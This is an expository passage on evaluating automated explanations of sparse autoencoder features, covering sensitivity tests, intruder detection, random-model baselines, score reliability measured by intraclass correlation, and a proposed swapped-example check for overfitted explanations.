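When text that fits an explanation fails to activate the feature, either the explanation or the feature could be responsible. To separate the two, Tian and colleagues test the feature without using an explanation. They take the ten short passages that activate the feature most strongly and sample five more that activate it, with probability weighted by activation. GPT-4.1-mini reads all 15 and writes ten similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it.

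One study sampled 10,000 features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with about a million, trained on Gemma 2 2B. After it removed features that were too rare or that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples, 2,061 remained. Most had high sensitivity, meaning that they usually activated on text similar to their examples. But of the 1,347 with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. An explanation can therefore score very well even though the feature often fails to activate on similar text.

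Ten texts give only a rough estimate of a single feature's sensitivity. A feature with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would score 0.5 or less about 3 percent of the time, so a few of the 82 may have scored low by chance.

The generated texts might also have failed because they were poor imitations, so Tian and colleagues asked people to compare them with the originals without knowing which were which. People rated 79 percent of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83 percent of the 24 passages that did activate it. With so few passages, the difference could easily be due to chance. Only one of the 62 failed texts seemed unrelated to the examples. The features themselves therefore seem responsible for most of the failures, although people may overlook a detail that affects whether the feature activates.

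Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with about a million. It also fell with width in all seven types of SAE in a second experiment, including Matryoshka SAEs. Absorption is also more common in wider SAEs and would lower sensitivity, but the study did not measure how much of the decline it explains. The averages exclude features removed by the filters, which were 51 percent of those in the smaller SAEs and 79 percent in the largest.

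Low sensitivity means that a feature doesn't activate on some text that resembles its examples, while low recall means that an explanation doesn't cover some text that activates the feature. The legal feature could have a sensitivity of 1 while its explanation, "contracts", has a recall of 0.2. Most of the 15 example passages would be contracts, so most of the generated texts would be too, and all of them would activate the feature. If a feature instead activates on only half of all contracts and on nothing else, "contracts" has a recall of 1, but its precision and the feature's sensitivity are both about 0.5.

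Comparing text written from the explanation with text written from the examples helps show whether the explanation is at fault. If 10 of 50 texts written from the explanation activate the feature but 45 of 50 written from the examples do, the explanation has probably left out a condition that the examples contain. Tian and colleagues saw some evidence of this. Adding automatic descriptions to their prompt made the generated text less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general. If only 10 of 50 texts activate the feature in both cases, a better explanation may not help much, and the cause may be absorption or a need for longer context.

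### Do the examples belong together?

An explanation can also fail because the examples have nothing in common that a reader could describe. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, test this with intruder detection. A person or a language model sees five passages with some words highlighted and tries to pick out the one that doesn't activate the feature. The other four activate it at a similar strength, while the intruder activates other features. Guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time.

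Paulo and Belrose did the test themselves on 56 features from a small model, SmolLM2 135M, and averaged 65 percent overall and 78 percent for the strongest activations. They scored above 80 percent on a third of the features and below 30 percent on one in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5 mostly scored lower than they did, but its scores ranked the features in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.85.

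If an explanation scores badly but people can easily find the intruder, the examples have a recognizable pattern that the explanation probably missed. If people do no better than guessing, the explainer may have had nothing coherent to describe.

A feature with more than one meaning can still score well. Suppose a feature responds equally often to baking and tax law, and a perfect judge sees four random examples plus an intruder about football. One time in eight, all four examples share a topic and the intruder is obvious. Three times in eight, the examples split two and two, and the intruder is still the only passage without a match. In the remaining half of cases, three examples share a topic, so the fourth looks as out of place as the intruder and the judge has to guess between them. The expected score is 1/8 + 3/8 + 1/4, or 75 percent, which is higher than the average in the study.

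In another version of the test, all five passages activate the feature, but one activates it more strongly or weakly than the rest. If a feature's meaning didn't change with strength, the score would stay near chance, which is 20 percent. When one passage came from the weakest tenth of activations and four came from the strongest tenth, Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weak one 51 percent of the time. With one strong passage among four weak ones, it did worse than chance. The strongest examples therefore tend to share something that the weakest lack, as the contracts do for the legal feature.

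### High scores on untrained models

An explanation can be accurate even when the feature reveals little about what the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models of several sizes and on versions of the same models with random numbers in place of their learned weights. They had Llama 3.1 70B explain and score 100 features from each SAE.

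For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, average fuzzing scores were similar for the trained and random versions, but in the smallest models the random versions scored relatively poorly. As a control, the researchers also ran the trained model with random noise in place of its usual representation of each word, using new noise every time a word appeared. Scores then fell to about chance, so the test could detect a complete lack of pattern.

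Features in the random models tended to activate on only one or a few words. A random network still processes the same word similarly each time, so an SAE can find a feature for it, and an explanation that names the word will be correct. In the trained models, features in later layers were less tied to single words, but the average score doesn't reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing SAE results with those from a random model.

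Explanations of single-word features can also be too elaborate. Suppose a feature activates on every "shall", and its strongest examples all come from contracts. The explainer might write "contractual obligations". A researcher can compare that explanation with a simpler one, "the word 'shall'", on non-legal text such as hymns. If the simpler one predicts the activations better, the feature is regular and the explainer's version has overfitted to the kind of text in its examples.

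### Scores that change when the examples are redrawn

The score can also be unreliable. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much scores depend on arbitrary choices in labelling. For each feature, they drew ten passages at random from the 100 that activated it most strongly, and had a language model write an explanation and score it. They repeated this with five separate draws. In other experiments, they changed the explainer or reworded the explanation without changing its meaning.

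Their main measure, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

ICC = variation between features / (variation between features + variation within a feature).

If features' true scores typically differ by 0.05 and redrawing the examples typically moves a score by 0.15, the ICC is 0.05²/(0.05² + 0.15²) = 0.1. The ranking of features from one set of scores would then be a poor guide to their ranking from the next. Van der Ben and colleagues regard ICC values below 0.5 as poor and those above 0.75 as good. In the table, the first number in each cell is for Pythia-160M and the second is for a larger model, Apertus-8B.

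| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| The explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| The wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

When the examples changed, the reliability (ICC) of simulation scores was about zero. Detection scores were also unreliable, even though all the draws came from the same 100 strongly activating passages. But both scores hardly depended on wording when the test passages were held fixed. So the scorer seems able to apply an explanation consistently, and much of the instability comes from the choice of examples.

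Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording of an explanation changed, so a small gain in fuzzing score after rephrasing is weak evidence that the explanation improved.

A steady average score can hide this instability, as it did when the text collection changed. Comparing the explanations doesn't reveal it either. Van der Ben and colleagues found that explanations from different draws remained similar in meaning even when their scores differed greatly. One reason may be that small differences in wording can greatly change what an explanation covers. "Contracts" and "legal documents" are close in meaning, but for the legal feature, "contracts" would have a recall of 0.2 and "legal documents" a recall of nearly 1.

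One proposed stability check for these scores is to repeat the process with several draws and be cautious if the ICC is below 0.5 or if the top-ranked features overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. This shows whether scores are repeatable across a set of features, but not why one explanation's score changed, because a new draw can produce both a new explanation and a new test.

### Swapping the examples

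A small addition can separate those causes. The researcher writes two explanations from two sets of examples and tests each explanation on both sets:

1. Draw two random sets of activating passages from the whole activation range, after removing near-duplicates.
2. Have the explainer write one explanation from each set, without seeing the other set.
3. Have the scorer judge which passages in both sets each explanation covers, without telling it which explanation came from which set.

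This gives four recall figures. Let R₁₂ be the recall of explanation 1 on set 2, and so on. The overfitting gap is the average recall on an explanation's own examples minus the average on the other set:

gap = (R₁₁ + R₂₂)/2 − (R₁₂ + R₂₁)/2.

Each explanation and each set appears once in each average, so any overall difference in quality between the explanations, or in difficulty between the sets, cancels out. The remaining difference is the advantage that explanations have on the examples they came from. The table arranges the same four invented recall figures in three ways.

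| Cause | R₁₁ | R₁₂ | R₂₁ | R₂₂ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both explanations are overfitted | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Set 2 is harder | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Explanation 2 is worse | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0 |

In the second row, explanation 1's recall falls from 0.95 to 0.60 on the new passages in set 2. The passages are a more likely cause than overfitting, because explanation 2 also does worse on set 2, even though it came from that set. Someone who tested only explanation 1 would miss this and might conclude that it was overfitted.

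Small samples can produce gaps by chance. The standard error of a recall estimate R from n independent passages is √(R(1 − R)/n), and a 95 percent margin is about twice that. With 50 activating passages and a recall of 0.5, the standard error is 0.07 and the margin is about 14 percentage points either way. Halving the margin takes 200 passages. The margin for the overfitting gap is also about 14 points if each set has 50 passages, recall is near 0.5, and the two explanations' mistakes are unrelated. A gap of 0.35 would then be convincing, but a gap of 0.10 would be within the margin.

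The check has the same limits as other tests on held-out passages. It will show no gap if both sets come from the strongest activations or from too narrow a text collection, and precision still needs a separate test. It follows from the definition of overfitting, but van der Ben and colleagues did not report scores from swapped examples, and the check still needs to be tested on real features.

If the gap is large, the researcher can combine the two sets, write a new explanation and test it on a third set. The table lists this and other next steps.

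| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Both explanations do much better on their own examples | Overfitted explanations | Write one from both sets and score it on a third |
| Both explanations do worse on the same set | Unstable score | Score both on a larger sample |
| The activating passages that the explanation misses are closely related to it | Explanation too narrow | Widen it, then test it on hard negatives |
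| The missed passages form a separate, unrelated group | Feature with several meanings | Explain each group and test each explanation separately |
| Text written from the explanation fails to activate the feature, but text written from the examples succeeds | Explanation too broad or missing a condition | Compare the failed texts with the examples |
| Both kinds of text often fail | Feature that skips similar text, perhaps through absorption | Look for a more specific feature that is active on the failures |
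| Nobody can pick out the intruder | No recognizable pattern | Try examples from a narrower range of activations |
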